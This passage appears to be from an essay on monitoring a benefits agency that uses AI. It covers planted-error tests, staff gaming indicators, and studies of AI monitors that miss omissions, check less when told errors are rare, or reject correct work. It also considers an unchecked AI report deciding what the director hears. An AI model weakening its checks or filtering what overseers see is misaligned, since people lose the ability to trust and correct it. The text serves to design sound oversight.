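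Some indicators will never have enough cases for this kind of test. If the system proposes 30 rule changes a year, the agency would need about three years of proposals both before and after a change to detect a rise from 40 to 60 percent in the share the agency adopts unchanged. It would learn more by asking an experienced official to read the proposals and compare them with what staff would have written.

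### When staff work to the measure

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials rely on it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. If the agency's indicators become targets, staff could game them. Officers could open the medical evidence without reading it, or warn each other about planted errors. Managers could ask the outside team to plant easier errors, or record a recurring fault as several one-off faults.

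A new law is about to put this kind of pressure on the payment error rate in American food benefits. The national rate was 10.62 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Under the law, most states with a rate of at least 6 percent will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits, and several states have invested in AI that looks for problems in cases. A state could respond by making fewer mistakes, but a finance executive quoted in the article points out that it could also cut spending by demanding more proof from claimants, which would make benefits harder to get even for people who qualify.

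Airports have long tested screeners with planted errors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied the false weapons that software adds to X-ray images at a European airport. Screeners caught 88 percent of them. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, 34 percent of the images looked unrealistic in some way, for example because a gun seemed to pass through another object. This was true of 65 percent of images where the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, and 8 percent of those where it had added the weapon to a bag.

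Unrealistic tests can hide part of a real decline in vigilance. Suppose that officers at the benefits agency recognise a third of the planted errors as tests and catch all of them. If they catch 80 percent of the others, the agency records a catch rate of 87 percent. If they later catch only 50 percent of the others, the recorded rate is still 67 percent, so the agency sees a fall of 20 points when the real fall is 30.

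The outside team can guard against this by keeping some kinds of planted error in reserve. If officers catch 90 percent of the familiar kinds and 65 percent of the new ones, they have probably learned the test. The agency should also avoid tying the results to anyone's pay or promotion. An office with a low catch rate needs a lighter caseload or better training, and its officers are more likely to cooperate if a low rate brings them that help. Some pressure on the results will remain, because managers want to avoid any response in the table that slows work.

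### When AI produces the monitoring data

The agency will be tempted to automate the monitoring too. An AI model could invent the planted errors, read the logs, compare tribunal rulings and write the quarterly report. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, who said the department no longer had the resources for a human in the loop. He wanted AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. He was talking about IT rather than benefits decisions, but a benefits agency with a shrinking budget would face the same choice.

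If an AI writes the report and nobody checks it, the AI's output could determine whether the director hears about a problem. AI would then influence the agency's warning system as well as its benefit claims.

AI checkers can still be very useful. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but all of them together caught 93. The systems evidently miss different things, so a second checker from another supplier is a partly independent signal. However, the seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false positives, so the results do not show how much time people would waste on errors that were not there.

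Omissions are a serious problem for a benefits agency because a claim can fail when nobody notices that a doctor's letter is missing from the summary. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI models that check clinical notes are poor at detecting omissions, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested made detection usable on individual notes. It contrasts this with the study of doctors and AI-drafted replies, where doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the errors but did about as well on omissions as on other mistakes. Human checkers would be worth keeping to look for omissions even if an AI caught more errors overall.

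An AI checker can also check less when it expects fewer errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), experimenters told an AI model how often drafts about company results contained errors, then had it review such drafts. When the rate they gave was accurate, a tenfold higher rate led the model to look up about five more figures per review. If the benefits agency gave its AI monitor last year's low error rate, the monitor might check less just as errors were becoming more common.

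An AI monitor can also be too suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by AI overseers on compliance tasks. Detailed accounts of how someone had done the work led some overseers to confidently reject correct work, though they did not make the overseers miss errors. The agency should test its AI monitor on correct files as well as files with planted errors, just as it tests its officers.

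It is safest for people to produce a small part of the data by hand. Each quarter, the outside team could draw 100 files, recount the measures without AI and compare the results with the automated report. It could also insert a false drop in one office's figures to test whether the warning reaches the director. The team, not the system's supplier, should keep the original logs, because a recount is no use if someone has already filtered the files.

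### Testing the indicators without past cases

The 60 and 15 percent figures in the planted-error calculation are guesses, and there is no record of past disasters to estimate them from. The agency can still test its indicators in three ways, each covering a different weakness.

The agency can run exercises that create both conditions. In a training office, some groups of officers would get 15 files a day and record their own view before seeing a recommendation. Other groups would get 40 files a day and one-click approval. An analyst would then try to tell from the indicators alone which groups were which. Suppose the catch rate gave a signal in 12 of the 20 groups with one-click approval and in 3 of the 20 groups that recorded their own view first. These are the 60 and 15 percent of the example, and they give a diagnostic value of 4. One more false alarm would reduce the value to 3, so the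 agency should treat even this figure as rough. A two-week exercise also cannot reproduce the slow loss of skill, and its extreme conditions are easier to tell apart than two real offices would be.

Dated forecasts test whether the people who read the indicators draw sound conclusions from them. Before each quarter, the inspector could write down a probability that the outside team, on deciding 100 of an office's files again, will disagree with more than ten of the decisions. The agency can score each forecast:

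score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 30 percent scores 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. After a few dozen forecasts, the agency can see whether the inspector does better than that and better than a colleague who expects each quarter to resemble the last. If not, even carefully measured indicators are adding little.

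Australia's Robodebt scheme closely matches this case and can show how the indicators would have behaved in a real institution, although it used simple automation rather than modern AI. From 2016, the government averaged people's annual income to claim that they had been overpaid benefits, and it removed much of the checking staff had done. Tribunal members ruled in 2017 that such averages did not prove a debt, but the government kept relying on them until late 2019. Two of the six indicators, files read and faults fixed, would probably have given a warning at least two years before the scheme ended. Robodebt cannot test the indicator the agency relies on most, which depends on planted errors, because nobody planted any in the scheme.

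An analyst who already knows the outcome will tend to see warning signs throughout the record. The test in Bristol shows how to limit this. Sibanda and Sibanda set their baseline from the earlier years and then went through the 2005 births in order, as if each had just happened. The agency could have someone prepare records from several institutions in the same way, remove the names, and cut each record off at a random date. Some records should come from institutions that automated heavily without a scandal, because the agency can't identify false alarms by studying only failures. If an indicator gives a warning about as often in the uneventful institutions as in the failed ones, the agency should drop it or measure it better.
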